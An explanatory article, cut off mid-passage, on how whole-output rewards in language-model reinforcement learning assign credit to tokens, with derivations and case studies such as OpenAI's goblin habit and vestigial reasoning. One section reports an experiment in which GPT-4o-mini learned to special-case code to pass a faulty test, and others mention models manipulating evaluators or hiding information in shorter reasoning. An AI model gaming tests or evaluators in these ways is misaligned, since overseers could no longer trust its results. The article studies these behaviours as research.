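# Finer-grained credit assignment in language model training as a remedy for spurious behaviours

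## How one reward for a whole output acts on every token

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each part of a course of action contributed to its result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The problem is acute for language models because an answer is often thousands of words long and the training algorithm applies a single score to every word. A correct solution to an algebra problem may include a needless apology, a pet phrase and an error that a later error cancelled, and training reinforces all of these as much as the step that solved the problem.

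A spurious behaviour is a feature that training strengthens even though it does not serve what the trainers wanted. Finer-grained credit assignment is one proposed remedy. It gives a separate score to each smaller unit: a step of reasoning, a turn (one action by an agent and the environment's response), or a single word. Some methods score each step with a judge. Others rerun the model from a given step to measure that step's effect, weight words by signals inside the model, or give a written correction at the point of the fault. Critics answer that the fault lies in what trainers reward, and that spreading a bad reward more carefully does not fix it. Much of this dispute depends on how a single reward for the whole output changes the model on average, which a short derivation shows.

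### From reward to update

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, this rule for choosing tokens is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Repeated drawing produces a sampled output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. The prefix $s_t$ is the prompt plus all tokens before position $t$. A scorer gives the finished output a reward $R$, called a whole-output reward. If $R$ depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or passed tests, it is also an outcome reward.

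Training tries to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. Nobody can sum over every possible output, but a standard identity turns the gradient of $J$ into an average over outputs that the model can actually sample. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the steps and arrive at the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

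Each term in the sum is the direction to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely after its prefix, and every term is multiplied by the same number, $R$.

In practice, algorithms use an advantage in place of the raw reward: how much better an output, step or token did than expected. Its sign decides whether the thing becomes more or less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in 2024, computes the advantage by comparison. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and sets

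$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

for output $i$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) assigns this value to all tokens of the output. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size, called a critic, to predict the reward at every token, and GRPO's appeal is that it does without one.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, the formula simplifies further. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, show that a correct output gets $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ count the correct and wrong outputs in the group. These values are +1 and −1 in an evenly split group, while a single correct output among sixteen gets 3.87. Apart from whether the answer was right, nothing about the output's text affects these values. GRPO also caps how far one update may move a token's probability,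 so tokens can get somewhat different gradients, but *Self-Credit* (2026) points out that those differences do not reflect what each action contributed to the outcome.

### The average update is already right

Now take one position $t$ and hold the prefix $s_t$ and the token $y_t$ fixed. Average the reward over all the ways the model might finish the output from there. Call this average $Q(s_t, y_t)$. Call $V(s_t)$ the average reward from the prefix before the model has chosen the token. The difference

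$$A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

is the token's true advantage: how much choosing it changes the reward that the model can expect, given how it usually continues.

Two steps connect this quantity to the policy gradient. First, $Q(s_t, y_t)$ can replace $R$ in the term for position $t$ without changing the expectation, because $R$ averages to $Q$ once the prefix and token are fixed. Second, subtracting any number that depends only on the prefix also leaves the expectation unchanged. To see why, suppose the model gives probability $p_a$ to a possible next token $a$. The direction that makes $a$ likelier, weighted by how often the model picks $a$, is $p_a \nabla_\theta \log p_a = \nabla_\theta p_a$. Summed over all possible tokens, these directions give the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. The subtracted number is the same for every token,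 so its expected contribution is also zero.

Subtract $V(s_t)$, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t, y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

This gradient is the same as before, so weighting every token by one crude number gives the same average update as weighting each token by its exact effect, provided that the current model wrote the samples. A token that makes no difference to the reward has $Q = V$, so its advantage and average update are both zero. Li, Miao and colleagues note in *OPPO* (2026) that tokens not causally responsible for the result receive updates "with zero expected contribution".

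A filler phrase in a correct answer gets a positive number, but leaving the phrase out gets one too, and the two balance. Among the outputs that reached the same point and went on to succeed, some contain the phrase and some do not, and training encourages both choices in proportion. The same is true of phrases that go along with success, such as "which completes the proof". A model may write that mostly when a proof has gone well, but outputs that reach the same point and omit the phrase succeed just as often.

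The literature sometimes confuses what happens in a single sample with what happens on average. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove that every token in a GRPO output gets an identical advantage. They call this a fundamental failure of credit assignment, which is true for any single output. They also derive a "bias" that grows with each turn of a multi-turn task, because GRPO subtracts the expected reward at the prompt instead of at the current state. But this error consists of rewards already received plus the difference between two state values. The next action affects neither, so by the identity above (which Mishra and colleagues also prove), the error adds noise to the gradient without changing its average.

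However, sharing one reward across all tokens makes each token's update noisy. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats an output's advantage as a sum of contributions from its tokens. The update for one token then contains its own contribution plus the contributions of all the other tokens, which together are far larger in a long output. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, reports that DeepSeek-R1's outputs averaged about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The random error that the other tokens add to a token's update averages to zero over many samples and is called credit noise.

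### A more precise estimate or a different objective

The derivation gives a test for whether a method that assigns separate numbers to tokens or steps is unbiased, meaning that it optimises the same objective with a different amount of noise. A method passes if the number it assigns to a token, averaged over the ways the output could continue, equals $Q(s_t, y_t)$, give or take an amount that depends only on the prefix. Exact advantages pass this test. Each one equals the change in expected reward from one position to the next, so, as Li and colleagues note, the advantages along an output add up to $R - V_0$, the reward minus the expected reward at the start.

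Training with estimated advantages can target the original objective exactly or only approximately. Running the model several times from an intermediate point and averaging the rewards gives unbiased token-level advantages without a critic, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). A learned critic takes less compute at that point, but *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) explains that relying more on the critic's predictions lets its errors into the update while lowering the variance. Training with such a critic therefore follows the original objective only approximately.

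Scoring each step of an output with a process reward model (PRM) usually changes what training maximises. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* tried, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step scores from its own step onwards, so training maximises the total score. If the PRM marks down needless apologies, a correct answer with an apology now earns less than one without, although the outcome reward scored them equally. That may be an improvement, but the apology may disappear because the objective now penalises it rather than because credit is more precise. Similarly, a PRM that favours confident phrasing would push the model towards it even if the outcome reward did not. PRM scores that equalled changes in $V$ would leave the objective unchanged, but there is no reason to expect such scores from a PRM that judges whether a step looks correct. Zhang therefore treats critics, PRMs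 and other judges as proxies until someone has calibrated them against what actually happens when the model continues.

Many papers report both kinds of method as credit assignment, but the two kinds are predicted to have opposite effects on a phrase that the reward itself favours.

### Eight outputs and one useless phrase

Suppose a model answers a prompt eight times. Four answers are correct and get an advantage of +1, and four are wrong and get −1. The model has a one in four chance of inserting a useless phrase that doesn't affect correctness, and two of the eight answers contain it.

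The push on the phrase is the change that the group makes to the phrase's log-odds, per unit of step size. Because the eight advantages sum to zero, the push equals the sum of the advantages of the outputs that contain the phrase, divided by eight. Two outputs contain the phrase by chance, and all 28 possible pairs are equally likely. In the last column, the scorer is flawed and gives a bonus of 0.1 to any output with the phrase.

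| Where the phrase appears | Pairs (of 28) | Push, correctness only | Push with the 0.1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct outputs | 6 (21%) | +0.250 | +0.269 |
| One correct, one wrong | 16 (57%) | 0 | +0.019 |
| Two wrong outputs | 6 (21%) | −0.250 | −0.231 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.019 |

Even if the scorer neither rewards nor penalises the phrase, training makes the phrase more or less likely in 43% of groups, though these changes cancel on average. Exact credit assignment would eliminate them by giving the phrase an advantage of zero every time.

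With the flawed scorer, the average push is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.019, or about 0.016 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Exact credit assignment keeps this push because the phrase now has a real effect on the reward. The push becomes 0.019 in every group, without the scatter that used to hide it.

The two kinds of push also add up differently. The random pushes are typically 0.16 in size, about nine times the systematic one, but they partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of groups. If the phrase's frequency stayed near one in four, the systematic total would overtake the typical random total after about 76 such groups. After a thousand, the systematic total would be 19 and the random total typically 5. A small error in the reward therefore matters more over a long training run than its size in any one batch suggests.

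### How a useless feature can still grow

Credit noise is the first of five routes, and real training runs are short enough and learning rates high enough for it to matter. Random rewards isolate this noise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove that when a coin toss decides each reward, GRPO's advantages are symmetric around zero, so the average update is zero before the algorithm's other components act. Models still change under such rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained an early version of the OLMo-2 model sixteen times on the same stored answers with random rewards. The model started at 13.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems. One run reached 80%, but the mean gain was 4.5 points, which implies that the other fifteen gained less than half a point on average. This result is about arithmetic and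 isn't direct evidence about phrases, but it shows how much a single run can change when the rewards carry no information.

Noise can also make the phrase permanent. If the phrase becomes so common by chance that all eight outputs contain it, there is no output without it to compare against, and the push falls to zero. Population geneticists call this pattern the fixation of a neutral gene. Exact credit would help more with this problem than with any other.

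A reward also affects unrelated tokens through shared parameters. The same parameters produce every token in every context, so an update that makes a useful step more likely also shifts the probabilities of tokens that had nothing to do with it. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) relies on the assumption that gradients at different positions of an output tend to point in similar directions, which it describes as well supported for this type of network. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions in a set of maths prompts with random tokens, kept the instruction to show reasoning and give a number, and again rewarded at random. Accuracy on real, held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The effect of training on meaningless questions thus carried over to meaningful ones. A habit can spread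 in the same way, and exact credit would not stop a harmless one, because the objective does not penalise it.

The derivation also assumed a cleaner algorithm than the ones in use, and each departure can add a bias, which does not average out:

- GRPO divides each output's update by its length. A wrong answer of 400 tokens thus spreads its penalty four times as thinly as one of 100, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Padding in a wrong answer gets a systematic push upwards. In that paper's experiments on a small Qwen model, removing this division and the one by the standard deviation made wrong answers substantially shorter.
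- Dividing by the standard deviation works like a step size that varies by prompt, as *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues, and much of the resulting bias is a harmless change of scale. *SocialRL* (2026) finds that the rest shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. It is not always harmless: *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces overconfident predictions of uncertain events to this division, and without it the predictions stayed calibrated.
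- Clipping, the cap on how far a token's probability may move, works by ratio. Under a cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 and a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002, which favours what the model already tends to write.
- Stale samples come from an earlier version of the model, usually because trainers split one large batch into several updates. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that token-by-token updates then match the whole-output objective only approximately, and less well the further the two versions drift apart. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that repeated updates on old outputs suppress the low-scoring ones far too strongly before training collapses. Innocent phrases in those outputs would go down with them.

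Researchers have not settled how much each of these matters. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations: clipping, test questions that had leaked into the model's earlier training, and the strength of the starting model. Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping is too weak to improve the model by itself, though it does make the outputs less varied. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain in performance from dropping the two divisions, but a large gain from switching to an algorithm that uses only fresh samples. Finer credit does not remove these biases by itself, because token-level advantages inherit them when used in the same clipped, length-divided formula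 on the same stale samples.

The route in the last column of the table is a misspecified reward, one that reinforces something its designers did not want. GRPO can magnify its effect. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when all outputs in a group are correct, or all are wrong, side rewards such as those for length or format dominate the advantage. In the example, if all eight answers were correct, their rewards would differ only by the 0.1 bonus, and dividing by the now tiny standard deviation would inflate that difference. The two outputs with the phrase would get an advantage of 1.73, whether the bonus was 0.1 or 0.001, and the phrase would get a push of 0.43, more than it ever received by luck.

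Finally, a habit may persist because the reward doesn't penalize it. If the model picked up a phrase before reinforcement learning began and the reward is the same with or without it, the phrase's true advantage is zero, and exact credit doesn't change how often the model uses it. Wang and colleagues describe search agents rewarded only for the final answer. An agent that ran several redundant searches before answering correctly gets the same advantage as one that ran only the searches it needed.

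They make a similar complaint about lucky guesses, but whether training encourages guessing depends on how accurate the model already is. On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. For a model that already gets 60% of such questions right, guessing has a true advantage of −0.35, so the ordinary whole-output update makes guessing less likely on average, even though it reinforces each guess that happens to be right. For a model that gets 10% right, guessing raises the average reward and has a true advantage of +0.15, so exact credit would encourage it too. Their remedy changes how heavily each group counts but still gives a lucky guess and a correct derivation the same credit. To discourage guessing in the weaker model, trainers would have to reward something besides the final answer.

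## Spurious behaviours measured in trained models

Researchers have studied several spurious behaviours closely enough to match them to these routes. These include ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, reasoning that has no effect on the answer, wrong answers that keep getting longer, faulty steps inside correct solutions, and correct answers reached by invalid jumps. In most of the cases below, assigning credit exactly for the same reward would not have prevented the behaviour.

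### A reward that favoured goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could select. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. By GPT-5.4, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

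OpenAI asked for playful language in Nerdy's standing instructions, which explains part of this. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, which points to a misspecified reward. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

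The comparison does not show whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves or playful answers that happened to contain them. OpenAI describes unknowingly giving high rewards to creature metaphors, but its outline of the feedback loop begins with a reward for playful style and a verbal tic that came along with it. If the reward favoured the word, then "goblin" had a positive true advantage and exact credit would have strengthened it more steadily. Exact credit would have removed any growth due to luck if the reward favoured only playfulness, but goblins would still have become more common along with playful metaphors in general. Replacing the creature words and scoring the outputs again would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

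Trainers applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions also rose in samples without them, by nearly the same proportion. Shared parameters would produce this pattern, because an update that raises a rare word's log-odds by the same amount in two contexts multiplies the word's probability by about the same factor in both.

The habit could also persist through fine-tuning data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate chosen texts, some of which are outputs from earlier reinforcement learning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Imitation reinforces every word of such a text, so a model can pick up the tic before a later round of reinforcement learning begins, and finer credit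 assignment in that round would not prevent this.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped when the personality was retired. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions. None of these fixes involved finer-grained credit assignment.

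### Reasoning that the answer no longer needs

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of this reasoning is left over from training and no longer has a function. Its main evidence comes from a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward depended on a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. After training, the model followed the rule, but its written reasoning was about other things.

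The post's author predicted that the model would give similar answers without its reasoning, and Arditi ran the test by forcing each response to begin with the recommendation:

| Condition | Agreement with the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Model reasons first | 99.5% |
| Forced to answer at once, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Forced to answer at once, instructions ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

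The author concludes that the model can mostly do without the reasoning, and attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar format. The format does matter, since changing the instructions alone recovered 7.7 points. But the remaining gap of 18 points is large for a choice between two options. If guessing scores 50%, the forced answers kept only 48% of the trained model's lead over guessing before the instructions were changed, and 63% after. The reasoning may still have carried some information, perhaps through a phrase that the model had learned to write for Canadian applicants. Separating the effect of the reasoning from that of the format would require a model trained to answer directly.

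The post also explains how such text could arise. Arditi and colleagues tried many hidden rules, including approving applicants with positive net income and approving those with negative net income. An untrained model that mentions income will probably draw the sensible conclusion, which is correct only under the first rule. In general, training made the model mention an attribute more often if using it had initially correlated with correct answers, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones.

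The author describes this as reinforcing whatever correlates with reward, whether or not it helps. But in the income example, the mention probably did affect the reward at first, because the model acted on it. Its true advantage was then positive or negative, and exact credit would have pushed it the same way. Once the model could apply the rule without writing it down, the advantage fell to zero and training put no pressure on the model to drop the text. The best explanation for the text's survival is therefore that the reward doesn't penalise it.

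In the comments, one reader doubted that useless reasoning would survive outcome-only training with a strong length penalty. The author agreed that a penalty would probably remove it, but worried that the model might learn to hide information in fewer words. The loan model might also stop writing reasoning, and its readers would lose an unreliable but possibly useful record. Neither the reader nor the author tested the idea. A length penalty can be part of a single score for the whole output, so it changes what trainers reward without making credit finer.

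### Measuring whether reasoning matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied the problem across many tasks and included the control that the loan test lacked. They define two measures. The first, causal importance of reasoning, cuts the reasoning short at each token and checks how much the model's answer changes:

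$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after the first $k$ of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score of zero means that the model was as likely to give its final answer before reasoning as after.

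The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. These results show that outcome rewards don't reliably produce meaningful reasoning, but not that they generally make it worse, since each measure fell on fewer than half the tasks. Both measures reliably rose when accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

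On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. A low score doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless, because the score is an average over positions, and a model that needed only the first tenth of its reasoning and padded the rest would also score low. To check, the researchers trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, direct answering did as well as reasoning, and was about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure was high, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points.

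A reward that ignores the reasoning explains why useless text survives, but not why reasoning that once affected the answer would stop affecting it. The model seems to have learned shortcuts on some tasks. When it had to apply a series of operations to a matrix, its accuracy rose while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out the intermediate matrices. Once the answer no longer depends on the text, noise in credit assignment can also change the text in any way, and an outcome reward won't correct it.

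Yu and colleagues then added either measure to the outcome reward:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \cdot \text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta \cdot \text{CIR}$$

SR stands for sufficiency of reasoning. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to 1 worked best. The reasoning improved while accuracy stayed level with ordinary training, and rewarding one property generally raised the other. Because a model could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers also scored the outputs with paraphrases of the question removed, and the improvement remained.

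This repair still gives one number to each output. Exact credit for the original outcome reward would assign unused reasoning an advantage of zero. That would stop the reasoning from drifting further, but it would not encourage the model to use the reasoning again, as the added reward does.

Fine-tuning on a few examples before reinforcement learning also raised both measures. The researchers tested this on eight tasks where both had been close to zero, using reasoning written by a stronger model, without the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance was about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without them. Sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. These results come from small models and puzzles, so they don't show how often frontier models write reasoning that they don't use.

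### Strange words in chains of thought

Long reinforcement learning runs sometimes make a model's chain of thought hard to read. OpenAI's o3 used "watchers" in an odd sense, apparently to mean people who might read its reasoning, and other models repeat words or switch between languages. One hypothesis is that these habits are by-products of credit assignment. If a model repeats a word by accident after a good piece of reasoning and then answers correctly, training reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning.

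This is right about a single update, but on average, updates do not make a useless behaviour more likely. It becomes common only if chance reinforces it for long enough or one of the algorithm's biases favours it. It would then persist because nothing penalises it. Meta's developers reported a pattern that partly fits this explanation when training a coding model. Gibberish became rarer early in training because it usually lowered the reward, but could increase later after some outputs containing it succeeded.

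Others think the strange words still help slightly. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation, and an odd phrase might move it into a useful mode or break up a repetitive line of thought. R1's performance dropped slightly when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language, which weakly supports this view.

If the words do nothing, exact credit would stop reinforcing them, but if they help even a little, it would reinforce them more reliably than a whole-output reward does. Deleting the words isn't enough to tell which of the two views is right, because the model then has to continue from text unlike its own, which was also a problem in the loan test.

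### What approved outputs can teach

*Vestigial reasoning* concerns text that no longer affects the answer, but reasoning can also do harm later, even if the answer that followed it was fine. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), another blog post, describes an experiment on reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution would fail that test, so the model had to write a special case into its code to pass it.

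The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten outputs per problem, selected honest solutions and filtered out any remaining hacks. They also checked the set by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed, which left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests and fine-tuned the model on the honest outputs, including their reasoning.

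After training, the model special-cased its solutions to new problems of the same kind more often. When the researchers used the same prompt for sampling and training, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The model probably learned the habit from the reasoning in the approved outputs. Half of these outputs mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered building a workaround for the wrong tests before implementing the correct logic. Fine-tuning taught the model to write this kind of reasoning without being told to, and the reasoning sometimes led to a hack.

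The hacking might also have spread through hidden quirks in GPT-4o-mini's writing, since models can pick up traits from text written by a copy of themselves even when the text looks unrelated. To test this, the researchers trained other models on the same outputs. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. But in every model it ended higher than after training with the prompt unchanged, so GPT-4o-mini's quirks can't be the whole explanation. Several readers suggested training on the code without the reasoning, which the researchers had not done but agreed would be valuable.

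This case most resembles the stale-sample route, because the training outputs came from a model given different instructions. Training the model to imitate them makes it more likely to produce whatever the deleted instruction had made more common, including talk about passing tests. The filter also removed the outputs in which such talk had led to a hack. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a perfect hack detector would have penalised the talk in those outputs.

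Finer-grained credit assignment could plausibly help here. If mentioning passing tests makes a hack more likely, then the mention has a negative true advantage under a reward for honest code. A method that estimated this advantage well could penalize the mention even when the output is honest. But a whole-output reward on fresh samples from the model would also discourage it on average. The researchers don't believe this mechanism causes reward hacking in today's frontier models.

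### Habits that grow under random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the 21.4-point gain that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made when trained with random rewards, along with its gains from other poor rewards. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box raised its score on the same test by 13.8 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. After training with random rewards, it did so in 95.6%. The habit happened to be useful for this model, whose solutions were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28% without it. Forcing each response to begin with a statement that it would use Python raised the model's score by 15 points without any training.

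Writing code can also hurt accuracy. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but its solutions with code were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for those without. Spurious rewards nearly always failed to improve models outside the Qwen family.

The evidence on clipping is mixed. Shao and colleagues tried four probabilities of reward, from 0.1% to 70%, and each eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, which is too consistent to be luck. When they removed clipping, performance rose in some runs and fell in others, as expected from noise alone. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* therefore attributes the growth of the coding habit to clipping, although Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping's effect is too small to explain the better scores.

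Leaked test questions may account for some of the improvement. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of test problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data. But leaks can't explain all of the improvement, because Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems.

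Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the choice of prompts decides the outcome. They gave random rewards to two models, using either 100 maths prompts or 10,000 varied ones:

| Model | 100 maths prompts | 10,000 varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths scores rise | Little gain on one maths test, a loss on another |
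| OLMo 3, after fine-tuning | Grade-school maths falls from 86% to about 32%; general knowledge slips from 65% to 62% | Maths, knowledge and instruction-following collapse after about 400 steps |

Their explanation is that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so those answers receive the most rewards by chance. When training repeats a few prompts many times, the model converges on the answers it already favoured, which helps if they are right. Training on many varied prompts instead rewards arbitrary behaviour across all of them, and the model's outputs become more random.

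This can't be the whole mechanism, because chance also gives those same answers low rewards most often. As Shao and colleagues point out, if most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones. Repetition could still let noise build up on each prompt until one answer displaces the rest. The explanation also doesn't fit the OLMo 3 result well, because a model that already gets 86% of grade-school problems right should benefit from producing its most common answers more often, unless it was much weaker on the training prompts. The two sets of prompts differ in topic, number and repetition, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

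The effect of random rewards can also depend heavily on what the model has already learned. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, on identical stored outputs with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the outputs, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9.

A combination of credit noise, clipping and shared parameters best explains these cases, though how much each contributes is unclear. Exact credit assignment would prevent all of these behaviours. If the reward is random, every token's true advantage is zero, so training would leave the model unchanged and clipping would have no effect. Ordinary rewards carry information, so random rewards are a best case for finer credit assignment.

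### Longer wrong answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout its reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that some of this growth may come from GRPO's division by length, which reduces the penalty for long wrong answers. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

When the researchers removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation from GRPO, answers still grew longer as the reward rose, but their length then levelled off. With the divisions in place, answers kept growing even after the reward had begun to rise more slowly. All five open-source implementations of PPO that the researchers examined also divided by length, although the formula for PPO does not.

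*RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested a simpler training method and found that learning from both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than learning from correct answers alone. This result also fits the explanation that the thinly spread penalty on wrong answers makes outputs longer.

The size of the effect is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is modest in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The formula supports this for right-or-wrong rewards, since the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Average length may therefore change little even as correct answers get shorter and wrong ones get longer, because the two pressures can largely offset each other. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens.

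*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when GRPO trained a small Qwen3 model. Some of that gap would exist without the bias, because hard problems take longer to work through and produce more mistakes, so comparing lengths after training is not enough to measure the bias. The experiment that removed the divisions is better evidence, although it removed both at once. Deleting the length division removes this bias without any drawback, whereas finer credit assignment would leave it in place.

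## The case for judging each step

Under an outcome reward, a solution that reaches the right answer by mistake earns the same reward as a sound one. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained on final answers calculated that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get 12, which is correct.

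Supporters of process supervision, which means giving feedback on each step, want the reward to depend on how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that this feedback directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, and that it should make the reasoning easier to interpret. Feedback on outcomes may reward a bad process that happens to reach the right answer.

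Uesato and colleagues add that a student needs the explanation as well as the answer. They also expect step feedback to reduce a model's incentive to manipulate its evaluators. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction could get a higher reward by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If evaluators judge each action when it happens, changing their preferences later does not raise the reward for that action. Uesato and colleagues still recommend outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete check of the result exists.

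This changes the objective, because a judge of reasoning would give the face-mask solution less than a valid one.

### From labelled steps to a score

To build a process reward model (PRM), developers first split outputs into steps, usually at line breaks. People or an automated method then label each step. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. They labelled every step before the mistake as correct, and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect. They discarded about a fifth of the data because the annotator often disagreed with others or the problem was ambiguous, and kept 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

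The habits that training discourages depend on how steps are labelled. *VersaPRM* (2025) sorts steps into good, OK and bad. A correct but redundant step, such as one that only offers encouragement, is OK, while a step that takes great effort to verify is bad. If trainers then count OK steps as correct, the model isn't penalised for empty phrases.

The PRM itself is usually a language model with a small added component. It reads the problem and the steps so far, and outputs a probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct. Training minimises

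$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big],$$

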